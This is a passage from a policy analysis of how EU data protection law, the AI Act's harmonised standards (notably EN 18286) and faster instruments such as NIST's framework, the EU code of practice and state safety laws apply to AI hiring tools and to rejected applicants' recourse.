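Article 22 protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Nannini and colleagues list it among the rules that apply to recruitment software. An employer could argue that it does not apply because a recruiter, not the tool, drew up the shortlist.

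The EU's Court of Justice weakened that reply in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer might get no explanation of the score, because the bank could not explain it and the agency would not be required to.

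The hiring case looks similar, because a low ranking almost always leads to rejection. But the vendor normally processes applications on the employer's behalf, while SCHUFA ran its own database, so the claim would probably be against the employer. Human involvement also has to be genuine. In a case about drivers Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that Uber had not shown its staff's role to be more than symbolic. Logs could be decisive, because an employer whose logs record 2,400 rankings in a year and no intervention by a recruiter will struggle to argue that a person decided.

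Article 22 has exceptions, including one for decisions necessary for entering into a contract. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically. An employer with three hundred would find that need harder to show. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms use this exception even where a person could have made the decision. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

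In February 2025 the court ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

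This goes further than any SC 42 standard. The judgment calls for what TS 6254 terms a rationale, since a justification that played no part in the decision would not describe what was actually applied. The judgment also suggests that a counterfactual explanation may satisfy the law. But this right, too, applies only if the decision is automated in the sense of Article 22.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a person took part. If an employer's decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, that person can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear how much detail the employer must give. An employer might answer that the tool ranked the applicant 140th and the recruiter read thirty applications, which would be accurate but of little use to the applicant. The article also gives no right to have the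 decision changed. If a recruiter genuinely considered the application but was misled by the score, the applicant can get an explanation under Article 86 but cannot use Article 22 of the GDPR to contest the result.

Discrimination law can help at that point, if the applicant finds evidence. In its Meister judgment of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a refusal to disclose anything may count towards a presumption of discrimination. Compensation is often modest. In Germany, an applicant who would not have got the job even in a fair selection can receive at most three months' salary. The employer may also take three months to answer a request for data, so the job will usually be filled before the applicant can contest anything.

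### Whether recourse belongs in standards

One argument for leaving recourse to legislators and courts is legitimacy. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, objected that standards bodies would make value-laden choices about fundamental rights, even though these bodies have little experience of such rights and consumer groups struggle to take part in standard-setting. The resulting complaints procedure might therefore favour software firms.

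Courts can also reach parties that a standard leaves out. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley to sue the software company Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools, although he had no contract with Workday. Mobley said he had been rejected for more than a hundred jobs. Unlike a court, a certifier cannot award compensation. A firm may also use a certified complaints process as a defence, even though it still assesses its own tool.

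Supporters of standards can answer that rights are of little use if vendors haven't kept the evidence. Even under a court order, a vendor cannot produce a log it never kept or rerun a model that no longer exists. Lawsuits also take years, and few people bring them. Many people don't use even simple appeals. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that patients appealed only 11.7% of the treatment requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2023, though insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that patients did appeal. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the rest would not all have succeeded, but many people seem to have accepted refusals they could have overturned.

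Recourse is also easier to specify than explainability or fairness. A committee could write: "The employer shall have a person who did not make the original decision review any contested ranking within ten working days, before the post is filled, and shall report each year how many rankings this changed." The clause specifies what must be reviewed, by when, and a result that an auditor can count, and it works even if nobody understands the tool. An auditor could also submit test complaints. Employers would object to the delay, and a review process that never changed a ranking could still pass, although the annual figure would show this.

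The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the process. Standards can cover logs, old versions, reviewers and deadlines, which need technical detail and apply in much the same way across countries. Whether the applicant has a right to the review, and what follows if it was wrong, depends on national law and on someone with the power to enforce it. The British system for financial complaints already combines a set procedure with enforcement. A firm generally has eight weeks to answer a complaint, after which the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and the ombudsman's decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. An AI standard could set a similar deadline, but creating an ombudsman for job applicants would require legislation.

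## European standards for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets out duties in broad terms and leaves most of the technical detail to standards committees. A firm that follows the resulting standards gains a legal advantage that an ISO/IEC certificate does not give.

### Broad duties and detailed standards

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for purposes named in the Act, including education, credit and employment, so the hiring tool is high-risk. The Act calls the tool's vendor the provider and the employer the deployer, and it places most of the duties on the provider.

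Articles 9 to 15 set out in general terms what the system must achieve in risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, and Article 9 requires the provider to judge any remaining risk acceptable. A vendor whose tool selects one group at 0.76 times the rate of another cannot tell from the text whether it may sell the tool.

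Since 1985, the EU has written product laws that state essential requirements and leave the detail to harmonised standards. The law on toys, for example, requires that small parts not choke young children, and a standard gives the dimensions of the cylinder that testers use to decide whether a part is too small.

According to the European Commission, the procedure begins when the Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised organisations: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. They write the standard, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. If an authority then suspects that a firm has followed the standard but still broken the law, the authority must prove it. Firms can meet the law without following the standards, but they must then produce their own evidence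 that they comply.

The presumption is especially valuable to a hiring vendor because, under Article 43, providers of employment systems assess themselves and need no approval from an outside body. In slides for a webinar aimed at potential clients, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (2026), Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli of the certifier BSI state that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. That is true of many regulated products and some biometric systems, but not of hiring tools. An inspector may therefore be the first outsider to check a vendor's tool against the law, and will need a more specific requirement than "appropriate" to do so.

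### From the first request to the postponement

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the Act. The Commission sent its request for standards in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on a final text, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matched the Act as adopted. The request covers ten subjects: data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

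JTC 21 was supposed to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but it missed that deadline and a later one in August. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of technical detail and the way they fitted together.

The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and allow an objective check of compliance with the law. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the firm's competence or resources. SC 42 has no such instructions from a legislator, and much of its work would not meet these criteria. The checklist gives JTC 21 no source for the missing numbers.

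In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise JTC 21, took exceptional measures to finish the work by the last quarter of 2026. National bodies normally vote on a European draft during public enquiry and again after it is revised. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, the boards allowed publication directly after a favourable enquiry vote, without the second vote, and gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts to finish.

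Some committee members objected that this would weaken the consensus that gives standards their authority. The second vote is the national bodies' chance to reject changes made after the enquiry. A trade union or consumer group with one or two experts may also find it harder to influence a small drafting group than an open one. But every month of delay left firms less time to prepare for duties that were due to begin in August 2026.

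In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone those duties and tie their starting date to the availability of standards or other support, so slow drafting could have delayed the law. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, cites delays in standards, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements as reasons for changing the dates.

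Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Mondaq gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amending regulation entered into force, six days before the duties for hiring tools were originally due to begin.

Vendors can therefore sell hiring tools that do not meet the Act's requirements for another 16 months. The effect can last longer, because a tool already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Discrimination and data protection laws still protect applicants in the meantime, but vendors do not yet have to produce the documentation and logs that would help applicants use those laws.

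### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting international standards, which the European Commission prefers where the texts fit the law. ISO/IEC 42001 was examined for Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, but was judged unsuitable. According to the Commission, this was because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk and their management systems have different objectives.

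ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, in practice on the organisation's own objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a fault in the hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 people with foreign degrees every year, and the vendor expects complaints to cost €5,000 and a repair €50,000. A vendor that considers only its own objectives will leave the fault alone, but under the Act the 200 rejections count as harm even if nobody complains.

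The difference is smaller in practice than these definitions suggest, because ISO/IEC 42001 also covers consequences for individuals and society. But the standard lets the vendor accept the fault under criteria the vendor sets, and the Act does not leave the vendor free to weigh applicants' rights against its own costs in this way.

In a 2024 brief, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, said that standards for the Act should start from risks to people, apply to AI systems and products instead of organisations, and be clear and prescriptive enough to follow. Soler Garrido and colleagues (2023) at the same centre had earlier found that ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on risk management, did not match this focus on people because it mainly covers risks to organisations.

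The mismatch with the Act doesn't make ISO/IEC 42001 a bad standard for its own purpose. Its drafters wanted one that any organisation in any country could use, while the Act's drafters wanted evidence that a particular product was safe to sell in Europe. The Commission could also cite its findings about the mismatch to help defend a separate European standard under the WTO agreement.

### What EN 18286 requires

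JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286, a quality management standard for Article 17, and sent it out for enquiry in October 2025. Despite the exceptional measures, the national bodies held a second vote on it, which closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and that it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it.

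The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), suggests a useful but more limited change than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which announced that "This standard changes everything". JTC 21 revised and renumbered parts of the text before the final vote, but the draft shows how this kind of standard works.

It defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. The vendor must list the legal requirements for its hiring tool and write a strategy for meeting them. For each essential requirement, it can use a cited harmonised standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, another standard or a method of its own. If it chooses either of the last two, it must justify the choice and provide objective evidence that the method works.

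The vendor must then translate the law into requirements for the tool that are complete, unambiguous, testable and "not in conflict with each other". The last condition is hard to meet for fairness, because equal selection rates and equal error rates usually conflict. The vendor would have to choose one, or set looser limits that are compatible. The draft doesn't specify which option to choose, but the choice would at least be on record.

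The vendor has to define "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for acceptable test results. It could again set a minimum ratio of 0.7 and pass a tool with 0.76. But an auditor could now ask how a limit of 0.7 meets the legal requirements the vendor has listed, because the limit has to satisfy the law rather than the vendor's risk appetite. A vendor without a convincing answer would be breaking the standard and perhaps the law. Otherwise, an auditor would probably accept the list of requirements, the test plan with its limits, and dated results for the version on sale.

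### Suppliers, incidents and complaints

The draft of EN 18286 is stricter than 42001 about the tool's suppliers. The vendor remains responsible for work it outsources and must keep suppliers' components under the control of its quality management system. It can't meet these requirements just by passing on the model developer's warning about unusual careers. A small vendor will still struggle to control a rented language model. It can test each new version and keep the right to change supplier, but it can't make the developer share its files.

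The vendor must also be able to identify each version of the tool, link it to the right documents and trace it to every customer. This would help an expert establish which version ranked the applicant 140th, but it would not guarantee that anyone could still run that version.

Once the tool is on sale, the vendor must actively monitor it and use feedback from affected people. The instructions for employers must, where applicable, describe how those people can contribute. The draft defines a complaint broadly enough to include the applicant's claim that the tool caused harm, and vendors must have policies for gathering information from complaints. But the draft doesn't require anyone to answer the applicant or review the ranking.

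The vendor must also report some faults to the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool could qualify. The vendor investigates the incident and must report it within 15 days if it finds that a causal link to the tool is established or reasonably plausible. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

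When the tool fails to meet a requirement, the vendor must tell whichever of these groups are relevant: market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (officially designated outside assessors), importers, distributors, the vendor's authorised representatives and deployers. The list doesn't include job applicants, so an employer could learn that last spring's ranking was faulty without the people it rejected ever hearing of it.

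The draft is also weak on consultation. It describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" for a system that recruits or manages workers, but only in an example attached to a recommendation that the provider "should consider" consultation. The provider can therefore comply without consulting any workers.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286, enquiry draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The organisation | A defined set of AI systems and their compliance with the law |
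| Who decides what is acceptable | The firm, considering the law that applies | The law, as the firm interprets it |
| Leaving out measures | Possible for listed controls, with a justification | The firm can choose its methods but must meet every applicable legal requirement |
| Serious incidents | Correct the problem and look for its cause | Also report to authorities within fixed limits |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity, after citation |

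Naderi and colleagues judged that the two standards still overlap heavily on management duties, planning, staff and reviews, but little on controls for individual products. A vendor with a 42001 certificate can therefore reuse much of its paperwork, though BSI sells services for both standards and has an interest in presenting them as complementary.

### What the presumption covers

A harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. The annex to the enquiry draft of EN 18286 claims three areas:

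- the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation
- Article 17(1), on the quality management system, including all thirteen of its listed elements
- Article 72, on monitoring after a system goes on sale

The thirteen elements include testing, data management, incident reporting and an accountability framework that sets out who is responsible for what. They also include risk management, which the annex covers only if the vendor uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The draft does not cover Article 17(2), which lets firms apply the quality management system in proportion to their size.

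CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* promised consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, and mentioned measures on human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. However, the enquiry draft leaves most of the detail on those subjects to other standards that JTC 21 has yet to finish. A vendor that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply only in how it manages its work. It must show separately that the hiring tool has suitable data, allows effective human oversight and is accurate enough.

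### The unfinished standards

The enquiry draft and BSI's July 2026 slides relate the main remaining documents to the Act. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Document | Article | Last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284 | 10 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Supports 10 | Draft, October 2025 |
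| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12 to 14 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Detailed requirements for logs | ISO/IEC 24970 | Supports 12 | Final draft, September 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft, July 2026 |

The Commission does not appear to have cited any of them by early December 2026, so EN 18286 is probably still the only one that gives a presumption of conformity. JTC 21 started with the framework and has not finished most of its parts. This is awkward for vendors because the draft of EN 18286 refers them to unfinished standards, such as prEN 18228 on risk management, which was still a working draft in October 2025. Some of the draft's references were also wrong. One clause cites a standard numbered 18288, evidently a slip for 18228, and an annex gives the same number to the standards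 on data and on conformity assessment.

The unfinished standards matter more to the applicant than EN 18286 because they deal with the tool itself. The bias standard could require the vendor to report several measures of unequal treatment, and the accuracy and robustness standard could set the sample size for a test. If the standards leave these choices to the vendor, as SC 42's documents mostly do, the presumption of conformity will protect firms that meet limits they set themselves.

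Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed companies and other organisations for *European AI Standards*, a study in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. Companies expected to need at least a year to put the standards into practice, longer than the original timetable allowed. They also worried about the cost of compliance and about how to turn the Act's general terms into technical measures. Smaller firms struggled to spare staff for committee work, so they had less influence over standards that would be relatively expensive for them to follow.

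The concern about time looks justified, although companies have a reason to emphasise such difficulties to researchers while legislators are considering a delay. A vendor that needs a year to prepare would have needed the finished standards by 2 December 2026 to be ready when its duties begin. EN 18286 was finished seven weeks before that date. The other standards seem to have missed it, even after the postponement.

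As an alternative to standards, Article 41 of the Act lets the European Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules and give the same presumption of conformity. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might also publish guidance to fill gaps left by the delay. Guidance could reach vendors sooner, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity.

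### Whether committees can settle questions of rights

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that standards bodies were competent to deal with fundamental rights, and predicted in 2021 that much of the Act's real rule-making would happen in standardisation. The Commission, the EU's courts and national governments have some control over the standards, but elected politicians do not write or vote on the text. The European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

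For example, when choosing between measures of fairness, engineers can calculate how much each group would lose under equal precision or equal selection rates, but they cannot determine from that calculation whose loss is easier to justify.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) describe what the committees could do about such choices in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*. The committees could make the choices themselves, which would give unelected experts a great deal of power. Or they could write down only what people already agree on, as one major standards organisation has usually done. On a disputed subject, such a standard contains little, so developers and users make the choices, while the standard's existence gives the public a false sense of safety.

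The paper instead recommends ethical disclosure by default. Standards would require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and people with legitimate authority in each setting would make the value judgements. A hiring vendor might have to publish selection rates, error rates and precision for each group. A regulator, or an employer negotiating with its staff representatives, could then decide which differences were tolerable.

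This proposal suits opaque systems because the vendor can measure all these rates without explaining any individual ranking. Its weakness is that it assumes someone with authority will use the figures. An employer that wants a quick shortlist may choose the measure that makes its tool look best, and applicants are seldom represented in that decision.

EN 18286 is closer to the approach that Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt criticise. In the enquiry draft, the vendor decides on the limits, and most of the evidence goes to auditors and authorities, not the public. This weakens the charge that engineers have settled questions of rights in this standard, because they have mostly left those questions to the vendor, who has even less claim to decide them. If a committee set the limits, the charge would apply, but people would know whom to criticise and what to change.

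### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of 143 JTC 21 members (about 79 people) worked for companies or consultancies and 9% (about 13) represented civil society.

The European Commission cited a different figure, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's group on inclusiveness sent to the experts in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee.

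Both sides claim a majority. The two counts used different methods, and the questionnaire covered only people who answered it. Much of the difference may also come from consultants, whom the Observatory grouped with companies but who might describe themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot easily check either count because CEN and CENELEC's online platform lists each expert's national body but not their employer, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

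A headcount is a poor measure of influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and draft text in between, while a volunteer from a charity may only have time for one call a month. Some smaller interest groups still hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly monitors the work.

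The EU helps to pay for this. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation €366,000, while Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million in project grants. This money covers standards on every subject, from toys to machinery, so only part of it supports work on AI. The Commission acknowledges that long projects, their cost and a shortage of skills still make it hard for such organisations to take part.

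The Commission's main defence of industry's role is that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Firms that sell AI systems could not make that declaration, and JTC 21 would lose much of its expertise. That loss is a good reason not to exclude these firms, but it does not explain why the public should not know who employs the people drafting the standards. On disclosure, the Commission replied only that somebody would have to assess how it would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

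### Two rulings on standards as law

The case for openness became stronger after a dispute about building materials in Ireland. James Elliott Construction had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building, and the firm sued its supplier. The contract required rock that met an Irish standard based on a European one, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the European standard.

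The Court ruled in October 2016 that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference is in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. A private organisation had written the standard, but the Court saw no obstacle in this because the Commission had requested the standard, monitored the work and published the reference. The Commission says it has since tightened its supervision.

If standards are law, people should be able to read them without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright and commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to know the rules that may apply to them.

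In the hiring case, these rulings should allow an applicant's lawyer to request the text of EN 18286 and check whether the vendor followed it. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and EN 18286 has had that status since its citation in October 2026. A request for ISO/IEC 42001 would not have the same legal basis unless the Commission cites that standard for EU law.

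The Commission does not extend this reasoning to unfinished standards. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effects, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Under this distinction, the public gains a right to a standard's text only when it is too late to change it.

The public enquiry partly makes up for this. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the Greek body put the whole draft of EN 18286 online. But the enquiry does not show who proposed a clause or what the committee considered and rejected. A reader cannot learn from it, for instance, who preferred "should consider" to "shall" for consulting workers.

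### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for minutes and for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. In July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the committee's working documents made public, and it wanted a better balance of interests on the committee. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

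In August the Commission had told the organisation that it did not hold the requested information. It repeated this to the Ombudsman, although seven of its officials were observers in JTC 21 and some could log in to the committee's online platform. The Commission's claim is consistent with this access, since the platform does not list employers and the standards organisations keep the minutes. But the Commission relies on close supervision to make a private process legitimate, and its position is weak if it doesn't know whom the drafters work for.

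The Commission also argued that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that set their own procedures. The Commission can reject a standard, but it may not interfere with the technical content during drafting as long as the drafters follow the law. Its officials attend meetings, explain the Act and point out problems early. It chose to have its own staff review the finished text, instead of the outside consultants it has employed for other standards.

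In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed their work meaningfully, and was trying to increase civil society's participation.

The Ombudsman nevertheless stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that are key to carrying out EU law. She made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. Those means include issuing the requests, paying grants to CEN and CENELEC, and deciding which standards to cite. But her suggestions are not binding, and most of the standards for high-risk systems were already well advanced when she made them.

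## Faster substitutes for general-purpose AI and agents

The hiring vendor must comply with European rules for high-risk systems, but the language model that its tool is built on falls under a different chapter of the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act regulates models and the systems built on them separately, often with a different company responsible for each. It is harder to write a standard for the model than for the hiring tool because the model is general-purpose, meaning it can do many kinds of task.

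### Why these systems strain a committee

A test has to be written for a particular use. The vendor of a specialised tool can define the applications it should handle, as the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires. But customers of a general-purpose model use it to write code, mark essays and rank applicants, and next year they will find uses that nobody has listed. A committee could write tests for fifty common uses, and a model that passed them all might still do badly at another.

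If a developer replaces its model every four months, a standard that takes the full three years and eight months will come out eleven model versions after it was proposed.

One model can underlie thousands of products. Vendors who test it separately repeat much of the same work, mostly without access to the model's internals. Testing it once, at the developer, is cheaper, but the developer doesn't know how each vendor will use it. Shared models may also spread mistakes. If ten employers screen applicants with the same model, a single flaw could lead all ten to reject the same person. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people, although its results for systems built on a shared model were mixed. An audit of one vendor cannot detect failures that recur across vendors.

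Agents are harder still. An AI agent plans a series of steps and carries them out through other software, with little human involvement. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection e-mails. Each action affects what the agent does next. If an agent has five possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences, so a tester can try only a tiny share of them.

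An agent's behaviour can also drift after release, for example as it accumulates memories. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. As of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents. Security researchers had classified the main attacks on agents, but too late for the drafters of the European cybersecurity standard to use that work in their working documents.

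Some clauses would still work, because ordinary software outside the model can limit what an agent is able to do, whatever causes the model to attempt it. A committee could write, "The agent shall not be able to send a rejection until a recruiter has approved it." An assessor can check this by instructing the agent to send a rejection that no recruiter has approved.

### Six quicker instruments

Governments and companies have not waited for the committees. The table compares six of the instruments they have used instead.

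| Instrument | Who wrote it | Time taken | What it obliges | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2023 | NIST staff, after public comment | 18 months | Nothing by itself | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it |
| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | NIST staff, after public comment | 9 months | Nothing by itself | As above |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | 13 independent experts | Just over 9 months | Signatories follow the chapters they sign | The EU's AI Office |
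| California's SB 53, 2025 | State legislature, but each developer writes its own framework | Under 9 months | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | As in California | About 9 months, then amendments | Much the same, from January 2027 | A new state office and the attorney general |
| White House Accord, 2026 | The White House and six companies | 4 months from signature to the first control standards | Nothing in law | Auditors the companies hire, and board committees |

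All six texts took less time to develop than any full ISO/IEC AI standard with a development time in SC 42's records. The times are not strictly comparable, because some of the six leave the hardest decisions for later.

### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

NIST published its framework in January 2023, two years after Congress ordered it. More than 240 organisations contributed. The framework groups 72 outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome reads, "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". The outcomes are written as statements, without the "shall" that marks a requirement, and a firm picks those that suit it. A vendor that says it follows the framework may therefore have done a great deal or very little, and NIST issues no certificates to show which.

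The profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to generative AI. It describes twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions. One of the risks is harmful bias and homogenisation, which includes many products sharing one model's faults. NIST thus gave firms guidance while SC 42 was still amending its vocabulary to cover generative AI.

State law has since given the profile some force. In Texas, a firm that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the profile or a similar recognised framework. This gives firms some reason to check for problems, since a firm that never looked could hardly use the defence.

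When one agency can write a text quickly, its government can also change it easily. President Biden set the profile's deadline in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The profile remained available, but in its AI Action Plan that July, the new administration called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. To make the same change to an ISO/IEC standard, a government would have to persuade other countries.

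### Zero drafts and standards for agents

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up the formal standards process from outside. Its staff collect suggestions from anyone, write a "zero draft" and offer it to a standards organisation as the starting point for a standard. By September 2025 they had released outlines for two zero drafts, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting models and datasets.

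A zero draft imposes no duties and needs no checking until a standards organisation adopts it. It could save months of early drafting, because an ISO/IEC proposal must include a first draft or an outline. People who cannot afford to join a committee can also comment on it. But national bodies in other countries may resist a text whose main questions American contributors have already settled, and negotiation could then take up the time saved in drafting.

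NIST is trying something similar for agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. The agency asked for comments on security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular industries. The law firm Pillsbury advised institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence procurement and supervision.

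Work on agent identity could help the rejected applicant, because an investigator could establish whose agent sent the rejection if every agent had a verifiable identity and a record of who had authorised it. But the announcement gives no date for a finished standard. Its goals concern adoption, security and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", and it does not mention recourse for people whom an agent treats badly.

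### The EU code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, long before any committee could have finished a standard for them, so the Act provided for a code of practice. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which began in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on three drafts, and the experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

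The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, covers only the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories to this chapter must assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must write a safety framework, report to the AI Office on each model and normally bring in independent evaluators. Signatories define their own risk tiers and decide what level is acceptable, but they must justify these decisions to the AI Office, which can challenge them.

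Providers do not have to sign the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still comply with the Act and demonstrate compliance in another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

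A developer that signed the transparency chapter must document its model for firms that build on it, such as the hiring vendor, and normally has 14 days to answer their requests for further information. The vendor could rarely obtain this by contract. Signatories to the copyright chapter must also name a contact for copyright holders and accept their complaints, but rejected applicants have no such channel.

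The process let far more people comment than many committee meetings do, but participants did not vote, whereas national bodies can vote against an ISO/IEC draft. The 13 experts decided what to accept. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model providers had attended separate workshops with the experts, while civil society groups had fewer chances to influence the text.

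### Safety frameworks under state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

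The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name the standards or require a certificate, so a developer could probably comply by explaining how it uses NIST's framework and which parts of ISO/IEC 42001 it considers relevant. But the developer must also follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promises to meet a voluntary standard may therefore make it a legal duty, which gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

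New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow the text of California's law closely, including its reference to standards. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

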